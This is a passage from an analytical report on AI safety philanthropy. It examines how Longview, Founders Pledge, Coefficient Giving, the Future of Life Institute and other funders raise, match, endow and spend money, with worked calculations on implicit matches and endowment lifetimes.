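Longview referred the fund's donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview had not evaluated in depth. After Townsend's review, the Risks and Resilience Fund had planned to split its money equally between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both of those funds were closing by the autumn of 2026, so small donors lost two of their main options within about two months.

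### What "directed" money means

Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. This increase of $177 million in about six months was almost three times what Longview directed in all of 2025. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the year's total would be about $350 million.

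These sums are much larger than what Longview itself pays out. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025), a job advertisement, says Longview directs money by recommending grants to donors and by spending from its own funds. Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a summary of American tax filings, lists only about five grants worth some $455,000 from Longview's US organisation in 2024. Donors, or other bodies acting for them, probably paid most of the rest.

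It is also unclear which years and causes the website total covers. If Longview directed $60 million in 2025, only $29 million of the $89 million is left for earlier years, and 2024 alone could account for most of that $29 million. The total may leave out Longview's early years or its work on nuclear weapons.

The money Longview directs may also include money that donors would have given to AI safety anyway. For example, a donor who already planned to give $5 million to AI safety might give $6 million after talking to Longview, all to groups it recommends. Longview would then have directed $6 million but added only $1 million to the field's funding. The other $5 million may do more good than it would have otherwise, which is a real benefit but separate from increasing total funding.

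Longview doesn't seem to have published how much of its total came from people who had never funded AI safety. Some of its growth in 2025 came from donors who already took the risks seriously and wanted help to give better, faster or more. The jump in 2026 would have required 1,770 people giving $100,000 each, so a few very large donors probably account for most of it. The total could fall just as quickly if one of them left.

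### Who pays the adviser

Longview's services are free, so other funders have to cover its costs. By July 2022 it had received $15 million from the FTX Future Fund and only $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy became a much more important funder. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists about $4 million for general support and a further $15.96 million in October 2024, both for Longview's operations, along with smaller grants for particular projects.

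Longview has other backers, including Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley and Justin Rockefeller, but hasn't published what share each provides. A rough calculation suggests Open Philanthropy's share was large. If each of Longview's 24 staff in late 2025 cost $300,000 a year, including offices and travel, the organisation would have spent $7.2 million a year. The October 2024 grant alone could have paid for more than two years of spending at that rate.

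This dependence is less serious than it would be for a research group. If Coefficient Giving, which now advises outside donors itself, stopped supporting Longview, Longview's donors could pay for the advice themselves. But Longview would have to persuade them to do so, and would most easily lose donors who are just starting to learn about AI.

Longview has shown some independence of judgement. It funded work on digital sentience while Good Ventures was staying out of the area, and in 2025 it supported American policy advocacy that it considered underfunded. But it shares its reasoning with other funders and sometimes agrees with them how much each will give, so their grants to the same group may not reflect separate judgements. Townsend thought this coordination was sensible because without it, two funders who both like a project may each wait for the other to pay.

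Longview is stricter about money from AI companies. It refuses donations from them, from their founders and board members, and from foundations those people control. Donors also have no say over its evaluations or its choice of focus areas. The rule appears to be recent, and it supports work such as Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), which typically offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for reducing the risk that a small group could use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Money from an AI company founder would be awkward here because applicants could propose limits on what AI companies provide to governments.

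The rule as written does not mention employees, so it does not bar Longview from taking gifts from Anthropic staff. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund educates donors much less than Longview does but moves much faster. Zhang, who spent ten years as a hedge fund manager and gave away part of his earnings, started the pooled fund in September 2023. It supports projects that need a quick decision, including research, policy work, and the testing and auditing of AI systems. It has roughly one full-time worker.

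Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang* puts the fund's early totals at more than $10 million raised and $7 million paid out. By 2026 the fund had raised over $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. About $4.6 million of this went through Manifund to 46 projects, an average of $100,000 each.

Some of Zhang's grants are far smaller than a large foundation would normally make. Zhang's Manifund profile lists a $13,000 grant to help an American doctoral student move to Britain for a temporary job in the government department responsible for AI. The student might have had to turn down the job if the money had taken six months to arrive.

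Zhang's fund makes quick decisions with a very small team, which leaves less room for a colleague to object than at Longview, where at least two people must consider a grant exceptional. Donors to the fund rely heavily on Zhang's judgement, and his public profiles of it don't say who they are, so outsiders can't tell whether it has brought new people into the field or given existing donors a faster way to pay.

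Zhang has also been a speculator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has chaired the investment committee at Founders Pledge, another donor adviser, so an applicant who fails to convince him at one organisation may have to convince him again at another.

### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge recruits entrepreneurs before they have much cash. Its members promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies, and it advises them on where to give. Most did not join because of AI, so Founders Pledge can reach people whom a specialist adviser would miss.

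Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is open to donors outside the membership as well. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Testing whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordinating about 130 policy organisations |
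| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

The grants total about $1.16 million, but members gave $200,000 of that directly, so the fund provided about $965,000. The two grants for manipulation tests were meant to produce results before the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

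Members and other donors also give through Founders Pledge outside this fund. For 2025, Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*, another summary of tax filings, lists $1.1 million for the Center for AI Safety, $726,000 for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and $584,000 for MATS. These three gifts total $2.4 million, more than twice the value of the fund's five AI grants in the first half of 2026. The summary also lists $562,000 for Longview, which both advisers could count as money they had directed.

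Like Longview, Founders Pledge relies on Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, for some of its own costs. Open Philanthropy gave it $4 million over two years, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*. The grant came from a programme that promotes effective giving across many causes, so Founders Pledge could keep this support even if its members gave nothing to AI safety.

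## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving: the largest funder recruits others

Open Philanthropy partly funded the work of Longview and Founders Pledge in advising wealthy donors. By 2025 it was advising such donors itself, and on 18 November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark the change. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many outsiders thought it and Good Ventures were the same.

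Cari Tuna had always wanted other donors to use Open Philanthropy's research. When she and Dustin Moskovitz started giving, most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't help much. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she said the staff could take on more donors once the couple were close to giving fast enough to spend down their fortune.

### From programmes to funds

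Open Philanthropy's programmes, which had been internal departments each covering one cause, became funds that other donors can contribute to. Each fund has its own web page, which shows some of its grants and names the contributors who agree to be listed. Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants within the cause a donor selects.

The model was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024. Before it opened, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy was already one of the largest funders of this work when a donor it had worked with before suggested a pooled fund. Twelve partners together committed more than $125 million. One of them, Anna McKelvey, said giving through such groups helps her and her husband avoid competing for staff and repeating other people's work.

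Donors can also ask for a list of grants to choose from, a series of briefings on a cause, or help with legal structures and checks on recipients. The partnerships team, which grew from two people to ten during 2025, provides this advice for free. It mainly looks for people willing to give at least $250,000 a year, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that there is no firm minimum.

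Alexander Berger set out the case for this work in the essay announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025). Three quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5 percent of their wealth. Donors often told his staff that they held back because they weren't confident of finding outstanding projects. If that is the real reason, good advice could lead them to give money that would otherwise stay invested, though donors may also find it easier to blame a lack of good projects than to admit their own reluctance.

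### How much other donors gave

Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million on the organisation's advice in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. The 2025 amount was up to a fifth of all the money it directed that year, a total of over $1 billion according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Most of this money went to global health. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published the AI safety share, but its other statements allow a rough estimate of the range. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. If 20 of them each gave $250,000 a year, their total would be $5 million a year. If more than half of the roughly $300 million from 2024 and 2025 went to global health, less than $150 million was left over the two years for AI safety and every other cause. The true figure could be almost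 anywhere between these two.

There is no total for 2026 either. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, wrote that the organization was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions (Muehlhauser, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Those billions are what the funders could afford to give, and they may give far less or take years to start.

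Good Ventures' own giving has meanwhile grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field:

| Period | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| 2026, expected | More than $1 billion |

Estimates for the year had differed in scope. In the spring, a Coefficient Giving hiring notice gave a figure of $1 billion for AI safety and biosecurity together. Muehlhauser expected about that much for AI from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors. By September, funding for the AI work in the table was on course to pass $1 billion, and biosecurity had received another $150 million.

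The other donors would therefore have had to almost triple their AI giving in 2026 to keep up with Good Ventures. The couple can probably keep giving at a high level for years. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the money already in Good Ventures at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds.

### Why AI donors usually give separately

A pooled fund can hide who its donors are. That hardly matters for work on lead poisoning, but an AI policy group may need to name supporters its audience trusts.

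Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that its AI work with other donors typically meant advising them on their own giving rather than setting up central pooled funds. Staff prepare a set of possible grants each quarter or year, and the donor picks from it. The reason for this approach is that grantees can then name the individual donor as their funder. Suppose a retired Republican executive wants to support a conservative think tank's work on AI. If she pays into a fund at Coefficient Giving, the think tank has to report a grant from an organisation best known for spending a Democratic donor's money, but it can name her if she gives directly.

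Each donor has to spend time on these decisions, and the recipient has more supporters to deal with. The method also achieves little if the donor wants to stay anonymous, because the think tank's audience can't see that the money comes from a different funder. Donors who would rather write one cheque can still pool their money. Coefficient Giving turned its AI programme, like its other programmes, into a fund, and its staff also refer people to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

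### The implicit match

Open Philanthropy describes an implicit match in which Good Ventures gives about one dollar for each dollar from other donors. The match applies to groups that limit any one funder to half their income.

The amount depends on the limit. Call it *s*, the largest share of its budget that a group will accept from one funder. If other donors give *X*, Good Ventures can give *G* only as long as *G* is no more than *s*(*G* + *X*). Rearranging this gives a maximum of *X* × *s*/(1 − *s*), so each outside dollar unlocks *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars:

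| Largest share from one funder | Unlocked by each outside dollar |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | $0.33 |
| 50 percent | $1 |
| 67 percent | $2 |
| 80 percent | $4 |

Suppose a research group could use $3 million a year, and Good Ventures will provide at most 50 percent of its funding. The group has $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from other donors. If a new donor gives $500,000 and Good Ventures adds the same, the group has all it needs, and further outside donations would bring in no more from Good Ventures. The first $500,000 would also have brought in nothing more if Good Ventures had already been giving as much as it wanted to.

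The match does not reduce dependence once a group has reached its limit. If a group accepts up to 80 percent of its funding from Good Ventures and always takes the maximum, raising another $1 million elsewhere will increase its budget by $5 million, but 80 percent of its funding will still come from Good Ventures. A donor looking for the biggest match would also choose the groups with the highest limits, which are the most dependent.

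The limit also magnifies the loss of a donor. If an outside donor who gives $100,000 leaves that group, the group has to turn down $400,000 from Good Ventures to stay within its limit, and loses $500,000 in all. The group would probably relax the limit for a year, but then the limit would give less protection.

Very large grants make such limits harder to keep. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. To keep Coefficient Giving's share to half, Redwood would need about $35 million a year from others, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025.

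### The claim of 2 to 5 times the value

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy claimed that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The marginal dollar is the last and least valuable one that Good Ventures gives to the field, not its average grant. Open Philanthropy based the claim on Good Ventures' limited scope, grantees' need for varied funders, Open Philanthropy's own blind spots and the field's general shortage of money.

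The shortage can't explain the difference, because it makes Good Ventures' marginal dollar more valuable too. Blind spots don't explain much of it either. Staff can't recommend a project whose value they have missed, though they can refer donors to other funds that might find it.

That leaves Good Ventures' limits and the need for varied funders. Both can apply to the same group, for example a think tank that needs a European donor and would also take money from Good Ventures. But a group that Good Ventures refuses to fund can't offer donors a match, so the whole advantage must come from the quality of its work.

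Counting the matched dollar as free overstates the value of the match, because Good Ventures could have spent it elsewhere. Suppose each dollar given to a group does *v* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. If an outside donor gives $1 and Good Ventures matches it, the group gains 2*v*, but Good Ventures has one dollar less for something else, so the net gain is 2*v* − 1. If the group is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant (*v* = 1), the net gain is 1, and the match adds nothing. For the outside dollar to do 2 to 5 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, *v* has to be between 1.5 and 3. If the matched dollar isn't subtracted, the multiple is 2 even when *v* = 1. Without a published calculation, outsiders can't check whether Open Philanthropy subtracted it.

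The amount subtracted should be smaller if Good Ventures would otherwise have left the money unspent. Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that when his team hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions of dollars that person would have directed usually go unspent for another year.

The estimate probably rests more on judgement than on measurement. Berger wrote in the renaming essay that for goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of catastrophe, calculating each grant's cost-effectiveness is less informative, and staff rely more on ranking grants and comparing them informally. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

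Todd's estimate that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high gives the claim some outside support, but only for the lower part of the range. Even this advantage may not have lasted, for two reasons. Berger had announced the day before Open Philanthropy published its claim that Good Ventures would reconsider some of the areas it had left in 2024. And each time a donor funds the best remaining grant, the next donor's best option is slightly worse.

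### Too few people to choose grants

By 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff said they were short of people to choose AI grants rather than money. Jake Mendel, who works on its technical safety team, reported grants of $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025 (Mendel, 2025, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*). Berger later gave figures of $46 million and $157 million in the letter. The team had tripled in size but still had only three grant investigators in November 2025, who each directed nearly $50 million.

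In March 2026, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. If they had to direct $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17–33 million. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a public list of funders, counts about 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving alone. That count is higher probably because it includes managers and support staff.

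Mendel chooses between applications, but he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. The researcher Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software does what it should. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

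Some commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. One assumed that 1,400 people work full-time in AI safety and 50 choose grants, or 28 per grantmaker. The commenter argued that many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and that renewing support for an established group should be quick. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that she thought it more useful to count the people who could join the field with funding. The commenter was not convinced, and suggested that if money is plentiful, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

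Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from people who were trying to hire. Muehlhauser and Mendel both wrote to attract applicants, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the former employer of the article's author. But 80,000 Hours also heard the same complaint from other large funders, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators said they were overloaded when they had nothing to gain from saying so.

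Several commenters asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its hiring standard or investigate grants less thoroughly. Mendel expected to lower the hiring standard a little, but feared lasting harm from lowering it a lot. The investigations did become shorter. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute. The faster process is much better for applicants, but it leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

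Recruiting donors does little to relieve this shortage if they all rely on the same investigators. When an outside donor asks for a list of grants, someone has to find and check the projects on it. A donor who has her own adviser, or who gives to a fund with separate staff, adds grantmaking capacity as well as money.

### Alexander's challenge

The strongest objection came from Scott Alexander, who asked Muehlhauser in May 2026 why Coefficient Giving didn't just send more money to five groups he named, if money was sitting unused for lack of staff. He thought each could make good use of another $10 million, even by Coefficient Giving's own standards. The groups were Palisade Research, Apollo Research, MATS, METR (which measures what AI systems can do) and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). He offered them as quick examples that he hadn't studied closely.

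Alexander then compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes served as an evaluator. The fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, using common-sense judgements about which groups seem good and need money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient Giving was urgently seeking staff and these groups still needed money.

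Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons why a good one might still have a gap:

- It wants more varied funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
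- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

A group may also have just won a large grant that Alexander hadn't heard about. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

Muehlhauser was less direct about the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was happy to fund many of its grantees generously and guessed that most of their gaps had the same causes. He knew things that made him doubt a few of them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacked and finding founders to build it, whereas the fund, as far as he knew, almost entirely responded to applications.

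This is a good answer to Alexander's either-or argument. A month of part-time work may be enough to decide that an established training programme deserves more money, but not to recruit someone to start a new one. The fund can therefore be useful even while Coefficient Giving still has too few people to recruit founders.

His answer is less satisfying for the groups still waiting for review. By his own account, some of them could have met the standard if anyone had had time to look. Temporary evaluators could do some of these reviews, even if they made more mistakes. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which applicants were only waiting and which it had doubts about. The fund could then act quickly on the applicants that were only waiting, but its evaluators would learn Coefficient Giving's opinion before forming their own.

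New donors can help with all four gaps, but only the first requires money from someone other than Good Ventures. Another Good Ventures grant, however quickly staff could make it, would not help a group that wants more varied funders.

### Are advised donors independent?

The donors Coefficient Giving advises have their own money, which they would still have if Good Ventures stopped giving. Tuna says that most of the organisation's funding partners, across all causes, are not part of the effective altruism movement, so a new scandal in the movement might hurt them less.

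It is harder to say whose judgement the recruited donors add. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving's staff sometimes disagree, as they did in 2024 over research on digital minds. A donor who followed the staff's advice could have funded that work, making grantees less dependent on the preferences of the couple behind Good Ventures.

She can't correct the staff's own errors in the same way. Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its technical safety funding, and a donor who followed its recommendations would probably have been slow too. The quality of grants can also depend heavily on one employee's knowledge. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without him, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, because she knew those areas less well. A critic in the same discussion thought most of the team still lacked a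 deep understanding of the hardest technical problems. He had sent Coefficient Giving about ten names, and many of them would have preferred to direct a regranting budget rather than leave their research for a full-time job.

The limits that grantees set on any one funder's share of their budget don't address this problem, because they don't account for funders who share an adviser. A group could get half its budget from Good Ventures and the other half from five donors who all follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations. If the Coefficient Giving investigator responsible for the group lost confidence in it, all six funders could leave within a year.

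How likely this is depends on how often the donors refuse a recommendation or make grants of their own, and Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published either figure. A donor who picks three grants from a list of 20 exercises some judgement, but can't pick what the staff left off. Tuna chairs Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, so she has an obvious interest in having others share the cost of groups her foundation supports, while a donor might do more good by funding groups the foundation refuses. Open Philanthropy's willingness to recommend work outside Good Ventures' scope counts in its favour, as does its habit of sending donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which can tell them if they think it is wrong.

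## The Future of Life Institute, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures: endowments

Good Ventures and any donor Coefficient Giving advises can stop giving next year. An endowment protects an organisation against that risk. It is capital that the organisation owns, invests and spends from over many years. The donor can't take the money back, and staff don't have to fundraise every year.

How long an endowment lasts depends on how fast its owner spends it. Suppose an organisation has $500 million that earns 5 percent a year. It can spend the $25 million of earnings every year and never touch the capital. If it spends $100 million, the capital falls by $75 million in the first year, and by more in each later year because less money is left to earn a return. In general, capital *K* with a return of *r* supports yearly spending of *S* for −ln(1 − *rK*/*S*) / ln(1 + *r*) years:

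| Spending per year | How long $500 million lasts |
|---|---|
| $25 million | Indefinitely |
| $50 million | About 14 years |
| $100 million | About 6 years |

These figures leave out inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, an organisation that wants to keep its purchasing power forever can spend only about $10 million in the first year. The figures are also based on a steady return, which the Future of Life Institute did not get.

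### Buterin's tokens

In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi launched Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and sent half of the coins to Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Ryoshi wrote that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. Fortune (2021) reported that in May 2021 Buterin gave about a tenth of the available coins to Covid relief in India, and that the price fell by 33 percent.

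The Future of Life Institute also received some of Buterin's coins that month and valued them at $665.8 million, according to *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). It had started the year with $2.4 million.

Selling that much of a joke currency is likely to push its price down. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If the whole loss came from Buterin's coins, and the institute sold all of them that year, the coins sold for about $542 million. The institute ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million.

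In 2022 the institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments, or 28 percent of what it had at the start of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. The accounts don't show how much of this loss came from cryptocurrency. The two years' losses equaled about 41 percent of the gift's original value. The institute no longer depended on its donor by then, but was still exposed to the markets that hurt Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried in the same year.

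### Where the money went

The institute's net assets fell to $11.6 million by the end of 2022 because it made $372.7 million in grants. Much of that money stayed within its own group of organisations. It gave $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, which is unrelated to Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure, and $25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation, which planned to start three to five new organisations a year. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists both grants, and Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* confirms the date of the second.

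That leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants. A spokesman, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the institute had moved the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift to a donor-advised fund and to non-profits that mainly manage assets. The donor-advised fund probably received much of the $185 million. Such funds don't publish the balances of individual accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much is left.

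The Lightcone Foundation now covers most of the institute's expenses. It gave $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. According to a note in the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, one donor supplied 99 percent of the institute's revenue that year. The institute created the foundation with its own money, and the institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board, so this dependence is less alarming than it would be for most charities.

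The accounts for 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the two years before give this breakdown, in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Staff pay | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
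| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

(Rounding makes some columns differ slightly from their totals.)

Spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold in two years, a sign that the institute now relies heavily on public campaigns. The 2025 accounts don't name the recipients of its grants. Earlier filings list $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risks, and $365,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The institute also funded research on the consequences of nuclear war, tools for checking the news and a project to conserve biodiversity, so only part of Buterin's gift has gone to AI safety.

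Kindora puts the Lightcone Foundation's assets at $174.4 million, apparently before the $45.2 million payment in 2025. With a 5 percent return, those assets would cover a payment of that size every year for a little over four years. The institute may be able to draw on the donor-advised fund after that, but outsiders cannot tell for how long.

### What the institute could afford to say

The institute is best known for an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. It has also asked governments to license AI development, and it lobbied successfully for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who doubts that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, told Bordelon that licences and limits on open-source models could protect the largest companies from competition. Cumming denied that the institute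 was helping those companies and said they spent far more on opposing regulation.

A charity that gets 80 percent of its budget from one foundation has to consider the foundation's reaction before it publishes such a letter. The institute had no such funder to consider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and it accepts no money from large technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It can easily do without this money. In 2024 it raised $85,000 from individual and new donors, less than two days of its spending, and in 2025 it did no fundraising at all.

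These opinions did not come from the endowment, and groups without one have also campaigned for a pause. But those groups need to find a donor who agrees with them, such as Tallinn, and keep that donor's support. Because of its endowment, the institute could take an unpopular position and still pay its staff the following year.

The Future of Life Institute's tax status limits it more than its donor does. As a 501(c)(3) charity, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, Cumming said. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, well below that limit.

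### The Navigation Fund

Jed McCaleb, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who joined two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early rounds, endowed his own foundation, the Navigation Fund, in 2023. It received about $1.31 billion that year and still had $1.29 billion at the end of 2024. It granted about $4 million in 2023 and $35.1 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. By early 2026 it was giving more than $60 million a year across all its causes.

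US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investments each year, or about $65 million on $1.3 billion. The fund's giving has therefore probably grown to about that minimum, a rate at which its capital could last indefinitely.

Very little of the Navigation Fund's money seems to go to AI safety. When it launched, the fund advertised for someone to give away $20 million a year for AI safety, according to the EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund*. But the programme officers listed in its 2024 tax filing worked on criminal justice, farm animals and open science. By February 2026, the fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* presented its causes as climate change, farm animal welfare and criminal justice, and did not mention AI.

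The filings give only a loose upper limit on the fund's AI grants. In its first two years, almost all its grant money went to three recipients, with $17.1 million going to Vanguard Charitable, $16.6 million to an animal charity and $5 million to New York University, according to Impala's *NAVIGATION CHARITABLE FUND*. If the animal charity spent its share on animals, at most about $22 million could have gone to AI, and the actual amount may be close to zero. Vanguard Charitable runs donor-advised funds, so its $17.1 million may not yet have reached any working charity.

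The fund does support one subject that Good Ventures left in 2024. It joined Longview and Macroscopic Ventures in offering grants for research and public education on whether AI systems could be conscious, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. These grants are useful to researchers who lost access to Good Ventures, but a group that tests models for dangerous abilities can't count on McCaleb's billion dollars, because an endowment makes a funder permanent without committing it to any particular cause.

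### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer and two colleagues founded in 2019. It was first called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and later Polaris Ventures. Its AI grants focus on preventing misuse, on the welfare of AI systems, and on helping advanced systems cooperate. It also funds animal welfare and projects that promote reason and democracy.

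It gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026, which would make it one of the largest funders in the field after Coefficient Giving. These totals may include some of its work outside AI. Its staff of about eight would each be responsible for more than $12 million in 2026.

Part of Macroscopic Ventures' capital reportedly came from tokens issued by FTX, where Donnelly was an early employee. It also invests for profit in the areas it cares about. The Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, along with Tallinn and Moskovitz. Macroscopic Ventures does not seem to have published the current value of its holdings, but the rise in Anthropic's share price would easily explain how it can more than triple its giving in a year.

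Investing this way lets a funder grow without finding new donors, since the profits pay for later grants. It also gives the funder a financial interest in companies that its grantees may want to criticise, and exposes it to falls in the same shares that several other funders hold.

### Spending now or saving

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for patient philanthropy. Most people prefer to have things sooner, so they pay interest to anyone who will wait. A philanthropist who cares as much about people living in 100 years as about people today can collect that interest. At a return of 5 percent above inflation, $1 million becomes about $131 million in a century. By then people may also know far more about how to use the money.

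This argument assumes that the money will still be useful later. Many people in AI safety expect systems that can do most human work within years, and think decisions made before then will largely determine how dangerous those systems are. Money saved for afterwards could be of very little use. Tallinn said in November 2023 that safety research "is not going to be there in time", and that he would put more effort into regulation.

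A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *r* be the yearly return and *p* the chance each year that extra money stops being useful for AI safety. If opportunities are otherwise equally good, a dollar saved for *n* years is worth ((1 + *r*)(1 − *p*))ⁿ times as much as a dollar spent today:

| Return | Yearly chance that money stops being useful | Years saved | Value of a saved dollar |
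|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 percent | 50 | $6.94 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 5 | $0.75 |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | 5 | $2.19 |

With a 5 percent return, saving is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is below about 4.8 percent. The last row describes a funder with shares in a successful AI company. The funder's wealth grows fastest when AI advances fastest, which may also be when it most needs the money. But it has to sell the shares in time, and could lose most of its capital if their price collapses.

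The calculation leaves out the return that grants can also earn. A researcher trained today may train five others within a few years, and a later grant cannot recover that time. But a funder that tries to spend everything at once will have to accept weaker projects, especially while experienced grantmakers are scarce. The best pace is the one at which the last dollar spent this year does as much good as it would be expected to do if saved.

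Donor diversification is a stronger reason to keep some money in reserve. When FTX failed, and again when Good Ventures withdrew from some areas, groups needed money within weeks. An independent funder with $20 million in easily sold investments could have kept many of them open while they looked for new donors. Holding back that much would sacrifice little even if AI timelines are short, and a funder could do it without building a permanent endowment.

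The endowed funders are spending their money at different rates. The Future of Life Institute spent more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024, and Macroscopic Ventures planned an even larger increase. The Navigation Fund gives at a rate it could sustain for decades, which is reasonable for a fund concerned mainly with prisons, climate and farm animals.

### Who can correct an endowed organisation?

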